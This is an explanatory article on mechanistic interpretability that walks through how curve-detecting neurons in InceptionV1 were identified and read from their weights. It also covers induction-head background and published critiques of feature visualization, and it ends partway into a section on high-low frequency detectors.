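# Feature detectors and induction heads: what has been found inside trained neural networks, and what it explains

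## What does it mean to find out what a neural network has learned?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. Neural networks label photographs, translate between languages and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the adjusting procedure and pick the examples, but nobody writes the computation that training produces. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

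Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes from its weights and the numbers that pass through it as it runs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into source code that a person can follow. Researchers are still far from doing this for whole networks, but they have had some success with small parts. The two best-studied cases are curve-detecting neurons in image networks and induction heads, which are components of language models that continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text.

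### From weighted sums to a trained network

The smallest unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a simple function. In many networks that function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a bias b, the output is

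ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

This output is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that process the same input in parallel, and researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer puts out. The next layer takes that list as its input. Without ReLU or a similar function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

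A neuron can detect vertical edges with only nine weights, one for each pixel in a three-by-three patch. If black pixels are 0 and white pixels are 1, the weights can be −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, with no bias.

| Patch | Columns of the patch | Weighted sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark on the left, bright on the right | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |
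| The mirror image | 1, 0, 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Uniform white | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

A uniform grey patch also gives 0, whatever its shade, because the left and right columns cancel. So does a horizontal edge, since the brightness along each row is constant. A slanted edge gives a value in between. For example, a patch with the rows 0, 0, 1, then 0, 1, 1, then 1, 1, 1 gives 2. Even for a detector this simple, the word "edge" is a summary of what the weights do, since a vertical edge with two thirds of the contrast also gives 2, and the activation alone is not enough to distinguish a slanted edge from a faint one.

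A person chose the nine weights in this example. In a real network, the weights usually start random, and training adjusts them. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For a network that gives probabilities, a common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 50% and about 0.11 for one of 90%. The training program calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, then moves that weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the slope for one weight is 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.002. The program repeats this process, called gradient descent, many times on fresh batches of examples.

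No step in the procedure mentions edges, yet filters much like the one above still appear. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took it as widely accepted that the first layer of a vision network trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to a line or edge at a particular angle. Neurons in deeper layers are harder to understand because they receive the activations of other neurons instead of pixels.

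### An image classifier and a language model

Much of the early work on vision concerns a single network, InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014, *Going deeper with convolutions*) designed it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. It has 22 layers with weights and uses ReLU throughout. It is a convolutional network, so it applies each filter at many positions across the image with the same weights. The first layer applies each of its 64 filters, which are seven by seven pixels, on a grid of 112 by 112 positions. Researchers who study the network usually count one filter as one neuron, however many positions it covers. Counted this way, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through by hand.

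Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that an earlier vision model had used fixed filters, whereas their own network learned all of its filters in training. They also wrote that although the network performed well, it was questionable whether this was due to the principles that had guided its design. The designers of a network decide how many layers it has and how large its filters are, but not which filter will respond to curves and which to fur.

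Nearly all language models now use a different architecture, the transformer. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the models discussed here predict the next token from the ones before it. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. From then on, each position in the text has a running list of numbers of the same length, called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues put that length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in.

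Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) consists of neurons of the sort described above and works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. Because every component only adds to the stream, its value at the end is a plain sum:

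final residual stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

(The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Because the equation is a sum, researchers can study one head's contribution on its own. The contributions are not fully independent, though, because what a late head adds depends on what earlier components put into the stream.

To show what a transformer's layers do, Elhage and colleagues first considered a transformer with none. This model goes straight from the embedding of the current token to the logits. It has no access to earlier tokens, so at best it can reproduce how often one token follows another in the training text, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". A language model can use the rest of its prompt only through attention heads, because no other component carries information between positions.

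### Three speculative claims

The idea that a single cell can signal one property of a scene comes from neuroscience. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve and found four main types. One type fired when a small dark object moved through its part of the visual field, but not when a straight edge did. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) described cells with an excitatory area next to an inhibitory one. The effects of light across both areas cancelled out, but a well-placed border between light and dark often drew a strong response, much as in the edge filter above.

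Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked whether researchers could study artificial networks in the same detail, neuron by neuron and even weight by weight. Their essay made three claims.

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks, a claim known as universality.

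A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the direction has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, then the feature has a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The general definition is needed because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so that no single neuron represents the feature. It is also needed for transformers, because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Individual neurons in an MLP layer are still significant, since a function like ReLU acts on each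 of them separately.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them. *Zoom In* gives the example of a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 that detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond more strongly when windows are in the upper part of the region it covers and wheels are in the lower part. Someone who knows which earlier neurons detect windows and wheels can tell from those weights how the network combines them to detect a car.

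Olah and colleagues called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of an idea even if it might prove just as wrong. They also reported that the research community was divided over the first claim: several studies had suggested that image networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns, and that neurons that seem to represent objects may be misleading. They had only anecdotal evidence for universality, though they thought that work on circuits could continue even if that claim were false.

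The claims are still hypotheses. Barez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field's core hypotheses, including descendants of the first and third claims, lack rigorous proof. They consider the idea that features are directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite representations that do not fit it. They also define a feature more strictly. The 2020 essay defined a feature as any number computed from the input, and a meaningful feature as one that genuinely responds to some property one can put into words. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to causally affect what the model does.

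### Response, role and origin

That extra requirement points to a distinction between three questions about any part of a network: what it responds to, what it does for the output, and how it came about. An answer to one does not answer the others. Suppose someone finds the edge filter from the table inside a trained network. A handful of test patches will show that it responds to vertical edges, but not whether the network uses it to tell a husky from an Eskimo dog. If every weight leading out of the filter were zero, it would detect edges just as well but contribute nothing to the answer. Someone who knew both its response and its use would still not know why training produced those nine numbers, at what stage they appeared, or whether a second training run would produce them again.

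Researchers use observation to find out what a neuron or head responds to. They run many inputs through the network and record which ones make it most active, or they draw artificial images and vary one property at a time. They can also have a program alter an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation, then look at the result. In a related method, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers relying on observation can also mistake one feature for another. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, which would be active on largely the same photographs.

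Ablation is the standard tool for testing what role a part plays in a network. The researcher removes the part, by setting its output to zero or fixing it at its average, and measures how much worse the network performs. The average is often the better choice because later layers may hardly ever receive a zero, and the unusual input may itself cause some of the damage. Later layers sometimes make up for a missing part, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the part was doing nothing. A large drop shows that the part matters, but not what it computes. Barez and colleagues also warn that an analysis can identify one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

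Reading a neuron's weights helps explain both what it responds to and what role it plays in the network. The incoming weights determine what activates the neuron, and the outgoing weights determine where its activation goes. The edge filter's nine weights determine its response to every possible patch, including those nobody has tried, which observation alone could not establish. Deeper in a network, the method requires knowing what the neighbouring neurons represent, and real neurons also have many small weights that are hard to interpret. But the method also provides a sharp test of understanding. Olah and colleagues argued that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights.

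Applying these methods to a finished network doesn't reveal how training built it. To learn that, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training, and they need to change the training itself. Barez and colleagues devote a chapter to this work, separating studies that follow a model through training from experiments that intervene on how a mechanism forms. Checkpoints can show that a part and an ability appeared at the same time, but both could have a common cause, which an intervention can rule out. For the edge filter, researchers could train the same network again on photographs without vertical edges and see whether the filter still forms.

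## How do we know that some neurons in vision models detect curves?

The weights of a neuron several layers into a network are much harder to read than those of the edge filter, so researchers usually start with the neuron's behaviour. They did this most thoroughly for a group of neurons in mixed3b (3b for short), an early layer of InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. As with edges, nobody trained the network to find curves.

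Olah and colleagues became interested in curves because curves fall between edges, which most researchers agree that networks detect, and things like ears, cars and faces, which many doubt that they detect. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, so an experimenter can make as many test images as necessary. Later in 2020, the same six researchers published a much longer study of ten curve detectors in 3b, with Nick Cammarata as lead author. They had expected the work to take a week, but it took months. Their study is probably the most careful case anyone has made for one kind of feature detector.

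### Four separate claims

People who disagree about whether a neuron "detects curves" may have different claims in mind, so the team separated four. In the table, a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero, and the examples in the last column are invented.

| Claim | Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve makes the neuron fire, and not something that often accompanies curves | The neuron fires at clocks because of the numerals |
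| Generality | The neuron fires at curves of many sizes, colours and textures | It fires only at dark curves on a light background |
| Purity | The neuron has no meaningful second function | It also fires at cat faces |
| Family | Together, the neurons cover all orientations | No neuron fires at curves that open to the left |

Most of the experiments concern a single neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in the layer), because some of the experiments took a lot of manual work. The team expected the main results to hold for the other nine neurons.

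### An image made to excite the neuron

The first experiment used feature visualization, a method described in *Feature Visualization* (2017), to change an image step by step so that the neuron's activation rose. The program starts with random noise and works much as training does, except that it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. This alone gives noisy pictures, so researchers usually add terms to the objective that favour more natural-looking ones.

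For the curve detectors, the result was always a curve, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety among the images. The images also had contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve and many short lines at right angles to it. The team called these lines "combing" and considered several explanations, such as the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, but did not settle on one.

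The optimised images are evidence for causality, because the program added everything in them to raise the neuron's activation. In a photograph, the curved rim of a clock comes with hands and numerals, and any of these might be what excites the neuron. The variety of the optimised images is also some evidence for purity, since a neuron that responded equally to curves and cat faces should have produced some cats. But the method only finds what excites a neuron most. If a neuron also fired a third as strongly for something unrelated to curves, its optimised images might still show only curves.

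### What happens on ordinary photographs

To see the rest of the range, the team ran 3b:379 on photographs from ImageNet. Its weighted sum before ReLU averaged about −200 and was above zero in about 11% of cases, so the neuron output zero the rest of the time. Positive values became exponentially rarer as they increased.

The team then sorted random images by how much they excited the neuron. The images that excited it most showed clear curves in the expected orientation. Weak positive values came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images with no arc, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the right orientation. The response therefore falls off gradually as an image becomes less like the ideal curve.

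Many of the top images showed clocks, however, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. To rule this out, the team worked out which neurons in the previous layer had made 3b:379 fire on each photograph. The value of 3b:379 before ReLU is a weighted sum of the earlier neurons' activations, so each earlier neuron contributes its activation times the connecting weight. An activation of 50 and a weight of 0.4, for example, contribute 20. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this method treats two steps inside the layer as one and ignores a ReLU between them. The team then used feature visualisation to draw all the contributions as one picture. For the clock photographs, the picture showed the curve of the rim.

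Cammarata also labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing how much each one had excited the neuron. The labels were curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated image. The team had sampled equally from each band of activations so that rare strong responses were well represented. The labels matched strong activations closely, but the neuron also fired more weakly at many images labelled unrelated. When the team drew the shares for these images, faint curves often appeared. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge by eye, partly because looking at hundreds of curves had produced afterimages.

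The team concluded that the neuron sometimes finds curves better than a person does. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than for the clear cases because the only labeller knew the hypothesis. The pictures of faint curves also came from the neuron's own inputs, many of which are line and curve detectors, so the pictures may show a curve more readily than the photograph justifies.

### Counting cases or counting output

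How well 3b:379 scores as a curve detector depends heavily on the measure. Strong responses are too rare to see on a plot of how often each level of activation occurs, coloured by label. Most of the visible area represents images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all, and few of those images are curves. Yet most of the images labelled as curves also seem to fall in this region, because it contains so many more images than the rest. Even a low rate of labelling errors there would produce more mislabelled images than there are strong responses, so the team did not report what fraction of all curves the neuron detects.

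The researchers also used a second measure, which weights each case by the size of the activation. A neuron's expected value is its average output, and each level of activation contributes its size times its probability. Suppose a neuron gives 0 for 8,900 of 10,000 image patches, 10 for 1,000 and 200 for the last 100. The strong responses are 1% of the cases, but they supply 20,000 of the total output of 30,000, or two thirds. The weighted measure better reflects a neuron's effect on the network, because the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight, and an activation of zero adds nothing. If anything, it understates the strong responses, since some later max pooling steps pass on only the highest value in each neighbourhood.

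By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That remainder is large for a neuron claimed to respond only to curves. The data are strong evidence that a curve is present when 3b:379 fires strongly, but much weaker evidence that one is present whenever it fires at all.

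### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test whether the curve detectors form a family, researchers rotated photographs that excite them and recorded how all of the neurons responded. Each neuron responded most strongly at one orientation, and its activation fell off in a bell shape on either side. As one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose. Neuroscientists describe cells in the visual system with similar plots of response against orientation, called tuning curves. The result suggests that the neurons detect the same shape at different angles.

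However, the ten neurons leave gaps in the circle of orientations, with two large ones at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team's partial explanation was that other neurons in the layer respond to curves in two orientations and help fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) examined these layers again with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that can pick out features spread over several neurons.

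Photographs are not labelled with the angle and radius of every curve, so the team also made simple drawings of curves. The best ones raised the neurons' activity up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs (a standard deviation is a measure of the usual spread). The drawings contain no clocks, wheels or other objects, so they are good evidence that the curves themselves cause the neurons to fire. They also support the claim that the neurons respond to curves in general, because the neurons tolerated a wide range of radii, and adding colour or filling the shape made little difference.

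This tolerance suggested that the neurons might respond to any shape with a piece in the right orientation. They respond weakly even to straight edges in that orientation, which can be thought of as curves with an infinite radius. The team tested this possibility with angles, shapes made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. An angle excited a neuron somewhat when one of its lines ran along the neuron's preferred curve, and most when the whole angle came closest to the shape of that curve. The team then rounded off the corner in steps, and each step raised the highest activation that the shape could produce. The neurons therefore respond to curvature itself, although partial matches also excite them.

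The drawings also exposed a weakness. When the team plotted activation against orientation and curvature, the plot had thin streaks where it should have been smooth. Two curves that a person could hardly distinguish could produce activations several standard deviations apart. The team called the neurons fragile, and expected that someone who could alter every pixel, not just these two properties, could find much worse cases. So "detects curves" is a good description of how the neurons respond to most curves, but we can't be sure how they will respond to any particular one.

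Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, shows that a plausible label can be wrong. On the drawings, it looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded, for no clear reason, at two other angles. In photographs, it fires at the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. "Tilted circle" accounts for all three responses, including the two that "curve" leaves unexplained. The team concluded that naming a neuron can involve a judgement call.

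Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four are behavioural and correspond to the experiments above. The other three concern the weights, and one of them is that artificial curve neurons with weights set by hand behave much like the real ones, as Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2021) found in *Curve Circuits*. Olah and colleagues conceded that, despite the seven arguments, the neurons may also fire, rarely or weakly, for another kind of image.

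### Do optimised images help people to predict a neuron?

Much of the criticism of this research concerns feature visualisation. If an optimised image explains a neuron, it should help other people predict what the neuron will do, not just look convincing to the person who made it.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether example images help people predict what excites neurons from across InceptionV1. Participants saw images that excite a neuron very strongly and others that have the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs excites it more. With optimised images as examples, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered several seconds faster. Ten people took part.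 In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% for optimised images and 91% for photographs. People who knew about such networks did no better than the others.

So optimised images are informative, but less informative than a few photographs. These are also best-case figures, because the two new photographs always came from opposite extremes of the neuron's range.

A second experiment, by much the same group, tested whether optimised images help people understand what causes a neuron to respond. These images are supposed to isolate the cause, showing for example whether a neuron responds to a dog's eye or to the whole face. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph affects the response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered a photograph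 with a square in one of two places and asked participants which version excited the neuron more. Participants who had seen optimised images were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who had seen photographs or other kinds of example, and 60% for those who had seen no examples. Simply choosing the version in which the main object was less hidden, regardless of the neuron, was right 63% of the time.

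The third study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested what people learn about a neuron's ordinary range, which matters for generality and purity. It collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons from nine networks. In the easy version of the task, with photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for all nine networks, and the newer networks were no easier to understand than InceptionV1. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and were close to chance when they were optimised images.

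These studies sampled neurons from many layers rather than singling out curve detectors, and results for individual neurons varied widely around the averages. In the first study, Borowski and colleagues noticed that the neurons people predicted easily tended to have clear shapes or parts of objects in their example images, as the curve detectors do. The case for 3b:379 also rests on photographs across its whole range and on drawings, so it would hold without the optimised images. The studies cast more doubt on quick descriptions of other neurons. Olah and colleagues considered optimised images and top photographs together to be "already quite a strong argument", and Cammarata and colleagues held that a glance at them usually reveals a neuron's main function. The 2023 results suggest that people mostly learn about the extremes of a neuron's range from such a glance.

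### Images that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which optimised images misrepresent what neurons respond to. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during optimisation. The circuit passes on the activation of, say, a feather detector when the input is a photograph, and that of a donut detector when it is artificial. Optimising an image for the circuit's output neuron therefore produces a donut, although on photographs the neuron responds only to feathers. The researchers did this for every neuron in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

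Nobody suggests that ordinary training produces such a circuit, but the experiment proves that a neuron's optimised image can differ from what the neuron responds to in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked an unmodified InceptionV1. Each neuron in its last layer stands for a known category, so they compared how the network processes that neuron's optimised image with how it processes photographs of the category. In the first two thirds of the layers, the processing differed about as much as it does between photographs of different categories. It became more similar only in the last third.

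An optimised image shows what activates a neuron most, but not how the neuron responds to other images. Imagine two neurons that both give 10 for a perfect curve and 0 for a blank image. One gives 5 for a faint curve and 0 for a cat, while the other gives 0 for the faint curve and 9 for the cat. Their optimised images would be identical. In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, someone who knows only the images with the highest and lowest activations, and those two values, has no guarantee of predicting the activation for a new image better than by always guessing the midpoint. They can't even reliably tell whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

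The theorem applies to generality and purity, because both depend on how a neuron responds to images that don't activate it most strongly. For 3b:379, the other experiments supply this missing information. The comparison inside InceptionV1 challenges causality, since a neuron might fire at an optimised image for different reasons than at a photograph. But it concerned neurons at the end of the network, and only a few layers come before 3b. The analysis of which earlier neurons made 3b:379 fire on real photographs answers this challenge more directly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis. They also recommend always combining them with other methods, as the Cammarata study did. Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel are co-authors of all four of these critical studies, so similar tests from other groups would be useful.

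### Does the network need its selective neurons?

Another objection accepts that a neuron responds to something recognisable and questions whether this matters. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron favours one category of image. If M is the neuron's average activation for its best category and R is its average for all of the others, then

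class selectivity = (M − R) / (M + R)

Morcos and colleagues scored each neuron's selectivity from 0, if it fires equally for all categories, to 1, if it fires for only one. They then removed neurons one at a time. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it did less harm (a rank correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and harm), mostly because of the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective neurons, or optimising images for single neurons, might be misleading.

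However, a neuron that barely affects overall accuracy can still matter a lot for particular categories. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test on AlexNet, an older image network that they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. When they removed a neuron that responds to beds, overall accuracy only went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10%. As before, a neuron's class selectivity was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell when it was removed, but it was a good predictor of the drop in the worst-hit category.

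Removing a neuron from a trained network also doesn't show whether the network had to learn such a neuron. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the loss that penalised class selectivity during training. Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy in one network, and reducing it in another raised accuracy by more than 2%. Training for more selectivity made every network worse. Networks can evidently classify images well without neurons that stand for single categories.

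None of this contradicts the four claims about curve detectors, which are all about what the neurons respond to. It is also weak evidence about how much the network uses them, because many categories of object contain curves, including clocks, cups and wheels. If a curve detector's activation averaged 6 on clocks and 4 on everything else, its class selectivity would be only 0.2, so it would count as unselective. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that they had not measured selectivity for features, and that their results might not apply to it.

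Earlier studies suggested that image networks rely mainly on texture, which raises doubt about how much they use shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this. It suppresses one kind of visual cue at a time and finds that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture but depend heavily on local shape, though modern training methods can reduce this dependence. A short stretch of curve is a local shape, so the result fits well with a role for curve detectors, although it concerns whole networks rather than particular neurons.

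The closest evidence about particular neurons is a 2018 study by Ukita, described by Leavitt and Morcos. It found that removing neurons with a strong preference for one orientation harms accuracy more than removing neurons with a weak preference. Curve detectors also respond to particular orientations, so they may well matter for accuracy in the same way. A direct test would need to remove all ten curve detectors together, because neighbouring detectors overlap and could partly compensate for a missing one. It would also need to count errors separately for each category, because an average could hide additional errors on clocks and cups.

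## Can the way a network detects curves be read from its weights?

The experiments on 3b:379 show when the neuron fires, but not how the network gets from pixels to that response. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided this problem into two steps, first understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The order matters because a weight means little on its own. A weight of 0.4 from neuron 97 to neuron 379 is just a number until we know that neuron 97 detects small curves. Then it tells us that a small curve makes neuron 379 fire more.

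### A curve built from smaller curves

The layer just before 3b, mixed3a (3a for short), contains simpler curve detectors. A curve detector in 3b receives the activation of each 3a neuron at 25 neighbouring positions, so the weights connecting it to each 3a neuron form a five-by-five grid. Its weighted sum includes every 3a neuron at all 25 positions.

Olah and colleagues plotted the grid of weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights formed the shape of the curve, and the weights around them were zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore responds most when the early detector fires at every point along the curve. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

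The following grid is invented but has the same structure. It shows the weights connecting an early detector of arches (curves like the top of a circle) to a later one.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

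Suppose an arch runs through the five cells with a weight of 2, and the early detector gives 10 at each of them. The contribution is 5 × 2 × 10 = 100. A straight line along row 2 excites the early detector weakly, say 4 at each position, and contributes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24. A bowl-shaped curve excites an early bowl detector and not the arch detector. The bowl detector's grid has −2 wherever the arch detector's grid has 2. If the bottom of the bowl runs through the middle of row 2, the contribution is 3 × −2 × 10 = −60, which ReLU turns into zero.

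These results match the pattern that the team had seen from outside, and the weights explain it.

In the real grids, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two detectors line up better, if the early one is slightly rotated relative to the later one.

### From edges to curves

*Curve Circuits* traced this structure back to the pixels. According to Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the team worked layer by layer, plotting the weights into each neuron, labelling the neurons those weights came from, and sorting them into families. The path to a curve detector runs through five layers.

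| Layer | Neurons on the path |
|---|---|
| First | Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one angle with the bright side in a fixed place |
| Second | Edge detectors that respond whichever side is brighter |
| Third | Detectors for lines and very small curves |
| Fourth (3a) | Early curve detectors |
| Fifth (3b) | The ten curve detectors |

The edge filter from the start can be used to reproduce the step from the first layer to the second. It gives 3 for a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, and 0 for the mirror image. A filter with the signs of all nine weights flipped gives 0 and 3. A neuron in the next layer that adds the two outputs gives 3 for both patches, so it detects a vertical edge whichever side is bright. This only works because of ReLU, without which each filter would give −3 where it now gives 0, and the sum would always be zero. Gabor filters in vision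 models almost always come in such opposite pairs, which helps explain why the curve detectors respond to both dark curves on a light background and light curves on a dark one.

The later steps mostly follow the rule in the grid above. The weights from one family of detectors to the next are positive where the smaller shape would run along the larger one. Short edges that follow a line excite a line detector, and lines and small curves that follow an arc excite a curve detector.

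### One pattern, rotated

Even with this rule, a person would have a great many grids to read if every pair of neurons had its own arrangement. They mostly don't. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, showed that the weights of one curve detector look much like those of the next, turned through an angle. This property is called rotational equivariance: rotating the image has the same effect as passing the activations round the family from one neuron to another. In terms of weights, if T rotates a neuron into another member of its family,

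weights from a to b = weights from T(a) to T(b)

with the grid itself rotated as well. Take four early and four later curve detectors at steps of 90 degrees. There are 16 grids between them, but if the equation held exactly, each grid would depend only on the angle between its two neurons. Four grids would then be enough, and the other twelve would be rotated copies.

A convolutional network has the corresponding property for position by design, because it applies the same filter everywhere, but nobody designed InceptionV1 to have it for rotation. The same essay reports other kinds of copies, including circle detectors for different sizes, colour detectors for different hues, and left and right versions of a dog-snout detector.

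To test whether they had understood these families, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It also learned curve detectors, along with detectors for object boundaries and for parted fur. The team was studying which features would form and made no effort to tune the network, so its accuracy was abysmal.

The symmetry is only approximate. The team chose the four curve detectors in its demonstration because they had clean weights and even spacing, and it warned that one member of a family may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception. Someone who studies one neuron and assumes the other nine are copies would miss these differences.

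There is also a newer account of why the family exists. As a curve turns through a full circle, the layer's activations change gradually and return to where they began, tracing a closed loop. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that this loop is the underlying feature and that each curve neuron responds to only a section of it. They trained a second network to describe the activations with groups of directions instead of single ones, and found one group that stayed active for curves of every orientation.

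They then split the loop into waves. A wave with one cycle per full turn accounted for 59% of the variation, one with two cycles for 18%, and one with three for 12%. The two-cycle wave has the same value for a shape and for the same shape rotated 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of neurons in InceptionV1 repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360.

This is a more compact description of what the layer represents, and it makes the number ten seem less important. The circuit stays largely the same, because ReLU still acts on each neuron separately and the weights into the next layer still start from individual neurons.

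### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

Someone who understands an algorithm should be able to rewrite it without copying it. Olah tried this with the curve detectors, using a small Python program to fill in the weights of an empty network according to the rules above. The network had hundreds of neurons over five layers and around 50,000 weights. Cammarata then extended the work for *Curve Circuits*, which compared the handmade neurons with the real ones on the same drawn curves. The handmade neurons' activations approximated those of the real neurons across a range of radii and orientations, but the handmade neurons were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

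So the algorithm that the team read from the weights is enough to produce something close to the real behaviour, at least on drawings. Building a working network from the algorithm is a much harder test than drawing a convincing diagram of it, because the network won't work if any step is left vague.

The comparison does not fully support Rabiza's conclusion that the team's breakdown of the circuit accurately reflects how it is organised, because two networks can respond alike to drawings for different reasons. InceptionV1 might have a second route to the same neurons, based on texture for example, which plain drawings hardly activate. The handmade neurons handle colour and texture poorly, which suggests that the real circuit contains something more.

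A stricter test would be to replace the real neurons with the handmade ones and measure how much accuracy InceptionV1 loses on photographs. The comparison on drawn curves can't show how large that loss would be, because later layers also depend on how the neurons respond to everything else in a photograph.

### Fine textures and dogs' heads

Curves are an obvious thing for a vision system to detect, and researchers may find a circuit easy to read when they already know what it should contain. High-low frequency detectors are a useful check because nobody had predicted them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in 3a that fire for fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as where the sharp feathers of a hummingbird's head meet a blurred background.

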